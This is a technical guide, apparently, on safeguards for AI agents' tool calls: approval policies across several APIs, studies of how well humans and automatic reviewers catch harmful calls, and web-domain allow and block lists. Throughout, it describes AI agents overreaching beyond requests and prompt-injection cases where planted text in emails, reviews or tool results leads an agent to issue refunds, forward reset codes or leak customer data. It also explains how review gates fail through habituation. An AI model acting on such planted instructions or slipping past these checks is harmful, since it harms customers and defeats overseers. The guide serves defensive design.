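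The developer and the end user share one channel, and the service gives both the same authority, so the problem can arise without injection in the usual sense, while the customer is using the chat as intended. Anthropic advises developers to set `always_ask` on every tool they would not let the end user run without review. In the shop, that means `create_refund`, even if `auto` performs well on other tools.

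The same distinction matters for incoming mail. If an agent reads a mailbox through an MCP server, an attacker's email arrives as a tool result and does not count as intent. But if a developer has each new email start a session, with its text as the first user message, anyone who knows the address can write text that the server treats as intent. A safer design would send a fixed instruction as the user message, such as "Sort the new message and draft a reply", and let the agent fetch the email with a tool. The email could still mislead the model, but its text would no longer count as intent for the calls that followed.

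### MCP calls in the OpenAI Agents API

According to OpenAI's *MCP connections*, the Agents API calls remote MCP servers itself, so the application does not need to handle each call.

In the September 10 edition of OpenAI's API reference *Agents*, the entry for an MCP server has eight fields, including the server's label, its address, a stored credential and `allowed_tools`. None sets an approval policy. If `allowed_tools` is null, the agent may use everything the server offers.

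The November 1 edition of OpenAI's *Agents* still shows eight fields for an MCP server. It also lists the inputs that an application can send to a session: a user message, a cancellation, a function result, and a response to a computer-use approval request. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the Agents API gained computer use, which means operating a browser, on September 29, with the application handling approval of website access. The API can therefore pause before an agent opens a website, but the list contains no input for approving an MCP call.

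A developer who moves the shop's agent from the Responses API to the Agents API would lose a safeguard. The Responses API holds every call for approval when an MCP entry omits `require_approval`, but a similar-looking entry in the Agents API lets the calls run. The example in OpenAI's overview of the service, *Agents API*, attaches OpenAI's public documentation server, where running calls without approval is harmless. If the developer attached the payment server instead, `create_refund` would run without a pause.

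The example also enables programmatic tool calling, which lets the model call tools from code it writes, and allows up to four subagents to work at once. OpenAI promotes programmatic tool calling as a way to chain calls and run them in parallel. Such an agent could make many calls before a person following the event stream had read the first. The application can cancel the current turn, but the refund may already have gone through by then.

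On October 30, OpenAI added an automatic review to the Agents API for eligible projects. It is off by default and its tokens cost extra. When a developer sets a session's `review` field to `"auto_review"`, a model approves or denies supported tool and permission requests based on the conversation's intent and the risk. This resembles Anthropic's `auto`, but OpenAI mentions only approval and denial, not a third outcome that passes the decision to the application. OpenAI's announcement refers to a separate guide for the list of supported requests, so developers would need to check there that MCP calls are included before relying on the review for them.

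Another change from the same day offers a rough substitute for approval. Developers can now replace the tool list of an existing session, and a change to an MCP server takes effect at the next model call. The shop could start every session with only the four lookups in `allowed_tools`, add `create_refund` after a manager agrees, and remove it afterward. However, the manager would be approving use of the tool, not a particular refund, so the agent could still choose the wrong payment or amount.

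### Keeping a pause with an application-run function

A more exact method is to take the risky action away from the MCP server and offer it as a function that the developer's application runs. OpenAI's *Functions* describes how the session stops at such a call and continues after the application returns a result. The shop's tools could look like this, with the access token for the payment server stored separately:

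```json
{
  "tools": [
    {
      "type": "mcp",
      "server_label": "payments",
      "transport": {
        "type": "http",
        "server_url": "https://mcp.payments.example"
      },
      "allowed_tools": [
        "find_customer",
        "list_payments",
        "get_payment",
        "list_refunds"
      ],
      "required": true
    },
    {
      "type": "function",
      "name": "request_refund",
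      "description": "Ask the shop to refund a payment.",
      "parameters": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "payment_id": { "type": "string" },
          "amount": { "type": "integer" },
          "reason": { "type": "string" }
        },
        "required": ["payment_id", "amount", "reason"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The agent looks up the customer and her payments as before, without a pause. When it calls `request_refund`, the session's status changes to `requires_action`, and the call appears in a list named `required_actions`:

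```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "turn_id": "turn_204",
  "call_id": "call_917",
  "name": "request_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "payment_id": "pay_7731",
    "amount": 4500,
    "reason": "The shop charged the customer twice for one order."
  }
}
```

Nothing has happened to the customer's money yet. The application can check the payment against the shop's records, show the request to an employee, or do both. If the employee agrees, the application makes the refund through the payment company's ordinary interface and returns the outcome with `success` set to true. If not, it returns an error message that the agent can use in its answer:

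```json
{
  "type": "agent.session.input.tool_result",
  "turn_id": "turn_204",
  "call_id": "call_917",
  "success": false,
  "error": "The shop has already refunded this payment."
}
```

Because the developer designs the function's arguments, the function can require the model to give a reason, which an approval request in the Responses API does not include. However, an agent that has followed a planted instruction may give a plausible reason for a bad refund.

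The function protects the shop only if the agent has no other way to issue a refund. Leaving `create_refund` out of `allowed_tools` removes the obvious one. A stronger measure is to give the MCP connection a token that can read payments but not refund them, if the payment company issues such tokens. A mistake in the tool list would then cause a failed call rather than an unreviewed refund.

By default, a session continues even if an MCP server fails to start. The shop's agent would then be unable to look up the payments, and might call `request_refund` based only on what the customer says. When the `required` setting in the example is true, the turn fails instead.

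Running the refund in the application also makes the developer responsible for handling crashes and lost connections. If the application issues the refund but stops before it reports back, the session still lists `request_refund` as pending. After a restart, code that runs every pending call would refund the customer twice. OpenAI advises developers to store the results of such functions under the session, turn and call IDs, and to check what happened before running a function again. An application should also take pending calls from `required_actions` rather than from the session's history, since a call in the history may already have its result.

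OpenAI's guide to sessions tells developers to retrieve the session after a restart, so the request isn't lost if the application missed an event. The same method works in Claude Managed Agents, where a custom tool sends the application an `agent.custom_tool_use` event and waits for the result.

The method is awkward if the shop distrusts the MCP server itself, because even the lookups the configuration above allows can send private data to that server. The developer would have to turn every tool on the server into a function and give up the hosted connection.

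### Other providers' APIs

**Mistral AI**, a French AI company, makes approval optional. According to Mistral AI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the developer adds a `requires_confirmation` parameter to a tool's configuration, and the API intercepts the call before it runs. The parameter works for connectors and for built-in tools such as premium web search, which `require_approval` in OpenAI's Responses API does not cover. Calls to tools without the parameter presumably run immediately.

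Several Mistral tool calls can be pending at once, and the application can answer them individually or in a single request. According to Mistral AI, if the application denies a call, the tool does not run and the model answers without its result.

**Anthropic's Messages API**, the company's interface for single model requests, can also connect to remote MCP servers, but the permission policies do not carry over to it. Anthropic lists them as a feature of Managed Agents, for the endpoints that handle agents, sessions and environments. A developer who moves an MCP server from the managed service to the Messages API should not expect to have `always_ask`, and needs to check what that connector offers before giving the model a tool like `create_refund`.

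**Microsoft Foundry**, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, has its own version of the Responses API. Microsoft's *Retrieve a model response* says requests can use MCP tools through either custom servers or predefined connectors such as Google Drive and SharePoint. Microsoft's GitHub sample explicitly sets approval to `"always"`. It doesn't show what happens when the developer omits the setting, so it is safer to keep that line when adapting the sample.

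Developers should check approval support in **Google's Gemini API and xAI's API** separately before connecting a server whose tools can change or send anything. Even if either API accepts a request copied from OpenAI's documentation, it might ignore an approval field that it does not support.

A developer can test any provider's default by running an MCP server with one harmless tool, connecting it without an approval setting, and asking the model to use the tool. If the call appears in the server's log before the application has approved anything, the API runs tool calls without approval by default. Repeating the test with the approval setting in place shows whether the API enforces it.

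## How well review of tool calls works

Requiring approval helps only if the reviewer can tell harmful calls from harmless ones. In experiments published in 2026, people approved many actions they should have refused, and in the largest experiment they did worse as they saw more prompts. Automatic reviewers can do better, but they also miss harmful calls and refuse harmless ones.

### What a reviewer has to judge

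A reviewer has to work out from a tool's name and arguments what the call would do, whether the user wanted it, what data it would send and to whom, and whether anyone could undo it. Even the 45-euro refund is hard to judge this way, because the arguments show the amount but not whether `pay_7731` is the duplicate charge or an unrelated order.

Search queries can be harder to review because they look harmless. Suppose the shop's agent can search the web through an MCP server and proposes the query "duplicate card payment refund rules Claire Morel order 20931". The call would give the server's operator a customer's name and order number, even though the topic fits the task and the tool only reads data. A careful employee might catch that, but would probably approve a query containing the code name of an unannounced product unless they knew the name was secret.

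Some harms don't appear in a call's arguments. Two hundred `get_payment` calls may together pull most of the shop's customer records into the context, even though each call looks fine. A command may also run a script that the reviewer hasn't read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 incident reports and counts 31 in which uninformative approval prompts played a part. One of its examples is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

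A tool's name and description don't reliably show what the tool can do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model read the name, description and argument schema of MCP tools and label what each tool could do, such as spend money or delete something. The model's labels exactly matched human annotators' labels for 69 of 100 tools it had not seen before. When Yan used the model's labels to simulate a rule against each type of action, 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped got through. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate on ordinary ones may be lower. But the model and the annotators both had the tool's description, which an approval request leaves out. An application can get the description from the tool list and show it to the reviewer, though the server's operator wrote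 that description.

### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Neither number shows that users were careless. If 2 of every 1,000 proposed calls are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of all calls. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. This isn't conclusive, since a plan gives users more to disagree with, and they may reject one because they prefer another approach.

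Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how this changes with experience across millions of interactions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give the agent more autonomy. Automatic approval was also a factor in 80 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. If an application asks for approval too often, users may therefore stop reviewing its tool calls entirely.

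### What people catch

In the largest experiment, Anthropic's own, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

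Anthropic published this result to justify replacing manual prompts with an automatic reviewer, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and people protecting a real database might read more carefully. Even so, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command that should have been easy to catch.

Yan found much better performance in a different setting. In the study, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked an average of 59.6% of this overreach. They approved the rest, including a \$12 travel insurance purchase (35% of participants) and a public post announcing that the user was traveling (21%).

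Not all of these approvals were mistakes. 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome. These participants may have done much better than Anthropic's testers because Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the recipient, amount or data involved. Frequent overreach may also have reminded them to look for it, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

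*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check an agent's finished work. It gave 36 participants programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made a mistake the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them how sure they were would not have identified most of the missed mistakes.

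The time participants spent on a task was a better sign of whether they had caught the mistake than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Seeing the agent fail may also have briefly made participants more attentive. They caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those groups are small, and across the whole experiment an earlier visible failure made no difference.

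A better display may not be enough to make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a browser agent with 12 participants each. In the last one, a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than with the old interface. In an earlier study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. These results suggest caution about the `reason` argument in the `request_refund` function from the previous section, because an employee who reads a sensible explanation may feel surer about a refund without checking it any better.

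### Habituation

The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits the pattern of habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity consider habituation a central weakness of confirmation prompts.

Evidence from real work is less clear. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in reviewers' earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But Yu and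 colleagues didn't measure code quality directly. The agents probably improved, since their makers updated them during the period, and that would have given reviewers good reason to approve more and comment less.

Habituation also makes past approvals a poor guide to what someone wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If an application adds a tool to the `never` list after a user has approved it ten times, it will stop asking for approval of that tool, even though the user may have approved it only out of fatigue.

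### What carries over to an API application

Most people in these studies reviewed code, shell commands or the work of a browser agent, and none answered approval requests from the Responses API or Claude Managed Agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also criticizes the wider research for relying heavily on controlled studies of artificial tasks. A developer can therefore learn little from the exact rates about how many bad refunds a shop's employees would approve.

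The shop's tool calls are in some ways easier to review than a coding agent's. A refund has a few arguments with fixed meanings, whereas a shell command can do almost anything. The application can also show the reviewer context that the arguments lack.

But the user of a coding agent usually gave it the task and knows what they wanted. A shop employee is judging a customer's request, perhaps in the middle of other work, and may have dozens of similar ones waiting. The causes of poor review in the studies (routine prompts, missing context and few visible failures) could all be present here.

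A developer can measure this directly because the application controls the queue. The application could occasionally show employees an invented refund request with an obvious fault, such as an amount larger than the original payment, and record whether they refuse it. The request never goes to the API, so approving it has no effect. Employees should know that the shop runs such tests, but not which requests are tests.

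An approval step can approve a tool call without anyone reviewing it, as the sample program in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* does. The program pauses before canceling an order, prints the tool's name, and approves the call. The sample is meant to show how to pause and resume a run, so a developer who copies it still has to add a way to decide whether to approve each call.

### Two calculations

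Suppose an agent under attack proposes five harmful calls, and a reviewer catches each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability of catching all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

At the 59.6% that Yan's participants achieved, the same calculation gives about 92%.

The calculation assumes that any one of the five calls does harm by itself and that the reviewer keeps going after catching one. But a reviewer who spots a request to forward password reset emails should stop the session, so the later calls never run. It is also doubtful that the reviewer's mistakes are independent. If they all come from the same cause, such as not knowing that a code name is secret, the reviewer may miss all five calls or none. In that extreme case, the chance of a miss stays at 10%, but a miss lets all five calls through.

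Some attacks need several calls to succeed, which gives the reviewer more than one chance to stop them. In the hotel example, the agent has to search for the reset email and then forward it. If both calls require approval and the reviewer misses each with probability 0.1, the attack succeeds 1% of the time. This again assumes that the misses are independent, but a reviewer who has accepted the search as part of the task may be more likely to approve the forwarding too.

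Mistaken refusals are the other side of the problem. If 2 of 1,000 calls are harmful and the reviewer refuses 5% of the harmless ones, the number of mistaken refusals is

998 × 0.05 ≈ 50.

Even if the reviewer catches both harmful calls, only 2 of about 52 refusals are correct. About 96% of the time, someone who investigates a refusal will find nothing wrong, and they may soon stop investigating. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of AI code review, cites earlier research on this "cry-wolf effect", in which repeated false alarms make people less likely to respond to a real one.

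### Automatic reviewers

Anthropic has published error rates for the automatic reviewer in Claude Code, which, like the `auto` policy, judges calls before they run. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 cases, and its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%.

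The reviewer works in two stages. A fast first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check looks again at what the first one flagged. If the published rates held for 100,000 calls, 200 of them harmful, the results would be:

| Reviewer | Harmless calls refused | Harmful calls missed |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | about 8,480 | about 13 |
| Both checks | about 400 | about 34 |

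The second check prevents about 8,000 mistaken refusals and lets through about 21 more harmful calls. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does. In Claude Code, a mistaken refusal usually leads to one retry, because the agent learns of the refusal and tries another way. In the shop, it might leave a customer without her money. But a missed call that deletes the shop's customer records could do far more harm than all the retries.

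In Anthropic's experiment with the paid testers, the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This comparison is weaker evidence because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

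Error rates also depend heavily on the test. After two weeks of work with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, Anthropic reported a 7% miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks, down from 12%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate well above Anthropic's 17%.

These figures may not apply to developers' own agents, even under the `auto` policy in Claude Managed Agents. OpenAI says that applications built on its Responses API or Agents SDK do not automatically get the reviewer it built for Codex. It recommends that developers who add their own reviewer for cybersecurity work give it the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge that action. The same advice would suit a payments agent.

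### When to ask

If people catch fewer dangerous calls after 50 approval prompts, removing the routine prompts might help them catch more. Fewer prompts can also save time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* argues that human review becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel, and reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under its previous default.

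Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. For another group in Yan's study, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions automatically and sent the other 10, including all 7 overreach actions, to the participant. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than those who reviewed everything. Fatigue may not have built up in the short session, so the benefit of fewer prompts might appear only over a full working day.

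The strongest reason to keep some approval pauses is that a few actions can do great damage and are hard to undo. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) repeats an Anthropic estimate that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible. If an application paused only for those, a reviewer would see about 8 requests per 1,000 calls, few enough to investigate individually. The application would have to identify those actions correctly, which is harder for a general shell command than for `create_refund`.

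*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching oversight to impact. Low-risk steps get logs and later checks, while high-impact ones, such as financial transfers and deletions, usually get a preview or approval. Anthropic advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, even when its automatic reviewer is on.

Approving a plan instead of each step also reduces the number of prompts, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists it among the ways to reduce fatigue. But a planted instruction may reach the agent after the user has approved the plan, so the application would still have to check that each later call is part of that plan.

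Unattended jobs have no reviewer, so a call that needs approval at 2 a.m. stalls the job until morning. That delay may tempt a developer to approve everything in advance. OpenAI recommends, again for cybersecurity work, that the application refuse the call if review times out or becomes unavailable. An overnight job at the shop could do the lookups and list proposed refunds for an employee to approve the next day.

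## Domain allow lists and block lists for web search and web fetch

A domain list either limits a hosted web tool to certain websites (an allow list) or bars it from them (a block list). Unlike a human reviewer, it applies the same check to every call. But it checks only domains, so it can't detect private data in a search query or a planted instruction on a permitted site. In both Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs, a web tool has no domain list unless someone adds one.

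### What a list filters, and what still leaves

For web search, a list filters the results. In the November 28, 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Web search tool*, `allowed_domains` limits results to pages from the domains it lists, and `blocked_domains` excludes pages from the domains it lists. For web fetch, a list controls which pages the tool can open. If the list does not permit a page, the model receives the error code `url_not_allowed`, according to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*.

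Suppose a travel assistant has read a user's mail and needs a hotel's cancellation terms. The developer has allowed only `hotel.example`, and the assistant searches for "cancellation terms booking 88213 Claire Morel". The allow list limits which results come back, but the search service still receives the customer's name and booking number. If no page on the allowed domain matches, the API returns an empty list of results rather than an error.

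The domain list is probably sent out with the search query, because Anthropic's error code `request_too_large` means that a search request is too big, "typically because of a long domain filter list". A company may therefore want to avoid listing the website of an unannounced partner.

A search query goes to the search service, so a planted instruction to search for a password reset code does not by itself deliver the code to whoever planted it. Leaking the code to the search service still matters if the company has promised to keep customer data away from other services, and the company's firewall may not prevent it. Anthropic explains in its documentation for the Claude desktop app that queries for searches run by the provider travel over the same path as requests to the model. A firewall that allows those requests can't block only the searches.

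Developers can cap the number of searches in a turn with `max_uses`, but a single query is enough to leak a name. They can also log the queries, which normally appear in the API's response. Newer versions of the search tool let the model search from code, and their `response_inclusion` setting can drop those searches from the response. Leaving it at its default, `"full"`, keeps the log complete. Giving the search tool to an agent that has no access to the mail is a more reliable protection.

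A fetch, by contrast, sends data to the website. The June 7 edition of Anthropic's *Server tools* warns that publishers may keep URL parameters, even if the customer has a Zero Data Retention agreement with Anthropic. A domain list for web fetch therefore limits who can receive data, unlike one for web search.

The two tools have separate lists, so the travel assistant needs both:

```json
{
  "tools": [
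    {
      "type": "web_search_20250305",
      "name": "web_search",
      "max_uses": 5,
      "allowed_domains": ["hotel.example", "city.example/transport"]
    },
    {
      "type": "web_fetch_20250910",
      "name": "web_fetch",
      "max_uses": 5,
      "allowed_domains": ["hotel.example"]
    }
  ]
}
```

If the developer restricted only the search tool, a link on the hotel's page could still lead the fetch tool to another site. If they restricted only the fetch tool, search results from any site could still bring planted text into the context. The fetch list here leaves out the city's transport pages because the two tools treat paths differently.

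### Anthropic's matching rules

These are the rules in the November 23, 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Server tools*, applied to the hotel's site:

| Entry | What it matches in web search | What it matches in web fetch |
|---|---|---|
| `hotel.example` | The domain and its subdomains | The domain and its subdomains |
| `help.hotel.example` | That subdomain, but not `hotel.example` or `api.hotel.example` | The same |
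| `hotel.example/terms` | Pages under that path | Nothing |
| `hotel.example/*/terms` | Pages whose path fits the pattern | Nothing |
| `*.hotel.example` | Invalid: the API rejects the request | Invalid: the API rejects the request |

Domain entries leave out `https://`. If a request contains both `allowed_domains` and `blocked_domains`, the API returns a 400 error. Anthropic states this rule for the whole request, so an allow list on search and a block list on fetch might also conflict. Using the same kind of list on both tools avoids this possible conflict.

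In web fetch, a list entry that includes a path matches no pages. On an allow list, the agent visibly fails to open pages, so the developer investigates. On a block list, the entry blocks nothing, so the fetch tool can still open guest reviews if a developer tries to block them with `hotel.example/reviews`. Even `hotel.example/*`, which looks like it covers the whole site, includes a path and so should match no fetched page.

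Older block lists are therefore worth checking. When Claude Opus 4.6 was current, Anthropic listed paths as supported in web fetch, with `example.com/blog` as its example. It is unclear whether Anthropic later changed the tool or corrected the description, but a team that copied the old format may now have a block list that has no effect on fetches.

Anthropic also changed how it reports invalid entries. In June, an invalid entry produced a tool error, but by November the API rejected the request, so developers now find the mistake before the agent starts work.

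A request can't combine an allow list with a block list, so a developer can't write some reasonable rules, such as allowing everything on `hotel.example` except `reviews.hotel.example`. In web search, they can instead allow particular paths on the main domain. In web fetch, they have to list safe subdomains one by one, and if the cancellation terms are on `hotel.example` itself, allowing that domain also allows the reviews.

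Look-alike characters are another weakness. In its June edition, Anthropic warned that a different domain written with a Cyrillic "а" can look identical to `amazon.com`. A block list for the real domain would not necessarily stop the imitation, but an allow list should exclude it unless someone has pasted it in by mistake. Anthropic recommends regular audits and, where possible, ASCII-only names.

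A short Python check can catch the main errors before the application sends a list:

```python
def check_entry(entry, tool_name):
    if not entry.isascii() or "xn--" in entry.lower():
        raise ValueError("Possible look-alike: " + entry)
    if "://" in entry:
        raise ValueError("Remove the scheme: " + entry)
    if tool_name == "web_fetch" and "/" in entry:
        raise ValueError("Web fetch won't match a path: " + entry)
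```

The code checks for `xn--` because domain names with non-ASCII letters also have an ASCII spelling that begins this way. Some of those domains are legitimate, so a person should review them before discarding any. The code can't catch imitations that use ordinary letters and digits, such as `hote1.example`, which has the number one in place of the letter "l".

### Organization settings

An administrator can set limits that apply even when a developer forgets to write a list. According to the November 23 edition of Anthropic's *Web search tool*, web search is available to an organization unless an administrator disables it in the Claude Console, where they can also restrict its domains. Administrators have the same controls over web fetch.

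As of June, Anthropic let a request narrow the organization's list but not expand it. Suppose the organization allows `hotel.example` and `rail.example`. A request can allow only `help.rail.example`, but if it adds `tours.example`, the API returns a validation error.

A company-wide allow list has to serve every team, so it will usually be too broad for any one agent. A travel assistant, for example, doesn't need the medical journals that a research team does. The administrator's list works best as an outer limit, with a shorter list in each application's requests.

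In Claude Managed Agents, the web tools are part of the built-in toolset. As of November 20, Anthropic's *Tools* lists web search and web fetch as enabled by default when a developer includes that toolset, so someone who adds it to get `bash` also gives the agent web access. A developer can remove either tool by setting `enabled` to false, and each tool's entry accepts its own domain list. *Claude Managed Agents Tools*, published notes on the service, reports that a prohibited fetch returns `url_not_allowed` and that search leaves out prohibited results, as in the Messages API. The notes also say that the environment's network settings don't apply to the web tools, which was true only until October 7, 2026.

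Google Cloud, which offers Claude models, adds its own control over Claude's web search through organization policies. The search appears to be off by default there, so the same request could work through Anthropic's own API and fail on Google Cloud until an administrator permits it.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's Agents API has an `allowed_domains` field for web search. A null value means unrestricted search, according to OpenAI's API reference. The search entry has no field for blocked domains, so a developer who wants to exclude one site would have to list all the permitted ones.

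OpenAI's definition covers null, but an empty list might mean either "no domains" or "no restriction". It is safer not to guess, given the fault reported with empty exemption lists for MCP approvals. If a program builds the list from a database, it should stop with an error when the database returns nothing.

As of late 2025, developers using the Responses API could list domains in `allowed_domains`, inside a `filters` object. The list accepted up to 100 domains and automatically covered their subdomains. Developers should check these details against OpenAI's current guide. They should not copy a search entry from one OpenAI API to the other, because the field is in a different place in each.

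Google uses the term "grounding" for basing a model's answer on outside sources such as search results. For the search tool in one of its agent-building products, Google Cloud describes three settings:

- "Excluded domains" removes up to 2,000 domains from the results.
- "Preferred domains" restricts the results to up to 20 domains.
- "URLs for context" names up to 20 addresses whose content the model uses directly.

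The second name is confusing because a preference suggests that other sites might still appear, while Google describes it as a restriction. A developer can check this by searching for a topic that none of the preferred domains covers and seeing whether any results come back.

The third setting is stricter than a domain list because it specifies individual addresses. If the travel assistant needs only the hotel's cancellation page and the city's airport timetable, the developer can supply those two addresses and leave out guest reviews on other pages of the same sites. This works for a fixed set of documents but not for open-ended research. Google's Gemini API has its own tools for search grounding and reading URLs, so these settings and limits may not carry over to it.

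With no domain settings from the developer, the tools behave as follows:

| Tool | Default |
|---|---|
| Web search in Anthropic's Messages API | Any domain the organization permits, once the request includes the tool |
| Web fetch in Anthropic's Messages API | Any domain the organization permits, subject to a rule on where the address came from |
| Web tools in Claude Managed Agents | Both on with the built-in toolset, and no developer list |
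| Web search in OpenAI's Responses API | Any domain, once the request includes the tool |
| Web search in OpenAI's Agents API | Any domain if `allowed_domains` is null |
| Google Cloud's agent search tool | Presumably any domain, since its lists are settings the developer fills in |

### Cached and live results

Web search in the Agents API also has a `mode`, which OpenAI defines as the source of the search results. It can be `cached`, `live` or `disabled`, which turns search off. With `cached`, the results presumably come from copies that OpenAI stored earlier, while `live` draws on the current web.

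Cached results reduce some risks. If OpenAI serves a stored copy, the website's operator receives no request and can't tell that anyone searched. The operator also can't show the agent a special version of the page or change the page during a session. If an attacker tricks the agent into requesting a web address that contains a stolen code, that address would be new, so there should be no stored copy to return and no reason to contact the attacker's server.

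A stored page can still contain a planted instruction. If a guest posted a malicious review last month and OpenAI stored the page afterward, the model may read the review even after the hotel has deleted it. Cached mode therefore does more to stop data from leaving through web requests than to keep hostile text out. OpenAI still receives the search query.

The drawback is that the information may be stale. A week-old copy of the hotel's cancellation terms is probably good enough for a first answer, but week-old train times are useless during a strike. Since the right choice depends on the task, developers should set the mode explicitly instead of relying on a default.

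Anthropic's fetch tool also caches pages, but this gives little protection. An address containing freshly stolen data would almost certainly not be in the cache, so the tool would have to contact the site. As of June, Anthropic managed the cache automatically to improve speed and avoid repeated requests, and warned that its behavior could change, so developers can't count on a stored copy of any particular page.

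### Six addresses under one list

Suppose the travel assistant's list has these three entries:

```json
["hotel.example", "help.rail.example", "city.example/transport"]
```

The developer first uses it as an allow list and then, in a separate request, as a block list. The assistant comes across six addresses:

- **Exact domain:** `hotel.example`
- **Subdomain:** `reviews.hotel.example`
- **Parent domain:** `rail.example`, when the list contains only `help.rail.example`
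- **Path:** `city.example/transport/airport`
- **Look-alike:** `hоtel.example`, with a Cyrillic "о"
- **Redirect:** `hotel.example/partner`, which forwards visitors to `tours.example`

Under Anthropic's November rules, the results would be:

| Address | Allow list, search | Allow list, fetch | Block list, search | Block list, fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact domain | Included | Opens | Left out | Refused |
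| Subdomain | Included | Opens | Left out | Refused |
| Parent domain | Left out | Refused | Included | Opens |
| Path | Included | **Refused** | Left out | **Opens** |
| Look-alike | Probably left out | Probably refused | Probably included | Probably opens |
| Redirect | Open question | Open question | Open question | Refused |

"Included" means that the list permits the page, though the search may not find it. "Opens" means that the list permits the fetch, though another restriction may still stop it.

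The fetch results for the path are the reverse of what the developer intended. The allow list excludes the airport page that the assistant needs, while the block list lets it through. The look-alike results are only probable because programs can differ in how they convert unusual characters, as Anthropic notes.

For the redirect, the block list stops the fetch because the requested address is on `hotel.example`. The allow list permits the requested address but not the destination, and Anthropic's matching rules don't cover that case. An unlisted address may also forward to a site on the block list. In search, the outcome depends on whether the service indexes the page under its original address or its destination.

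Developers can use two domains they control to test whether a fetch tool follows redirects to domains outside its allow list. They allow only the first domain, put a page there that redirects to the second, and ask the agent to fetch that page. If the second server's log shows a request, the tool followed the redirect. Each test should use a new URL so that the tool doesn't return a cached result instead of making a request.

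For OpenAI's Agents API, the reference definition of `allowed_domains` makes clear only how an exact domain match is treated. It gives no rule for subdomains, parent domains, paths, look-alikes or redirects, and the API has no block list. In the Responses API, as of late 2025, an allowed domain also covered its subdomains. Google Cloud's description of excluded and preferred domains also covers only exact matches. Its examples, `www.example.com` and `example.com`, show that both forms are acceptable but not whether the second covers the first. Developers using either provider should test the other five cases before relying on a list.

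### Allow lists and block lists as protection

A block list offers little protection against an attacker who can choose the domain, because anyone can cheaply register a new one that isn't on the list. Google's limit of 2,000 excluded domains is ample for blocking unreliable publishers but tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of registered domains. Block lists are better suited to known, stable problems, such as keeping a competitor's marketing pages out of search results.

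An allow list automatically excludes the attacker's new domain, so Anthropic suggests using one for web fetch when data exfiltration is a concern. The list works only if the tool doesn't follow redirects to domains outside it, and it doesn't block text planted on a permitted site, such as the hotel review.

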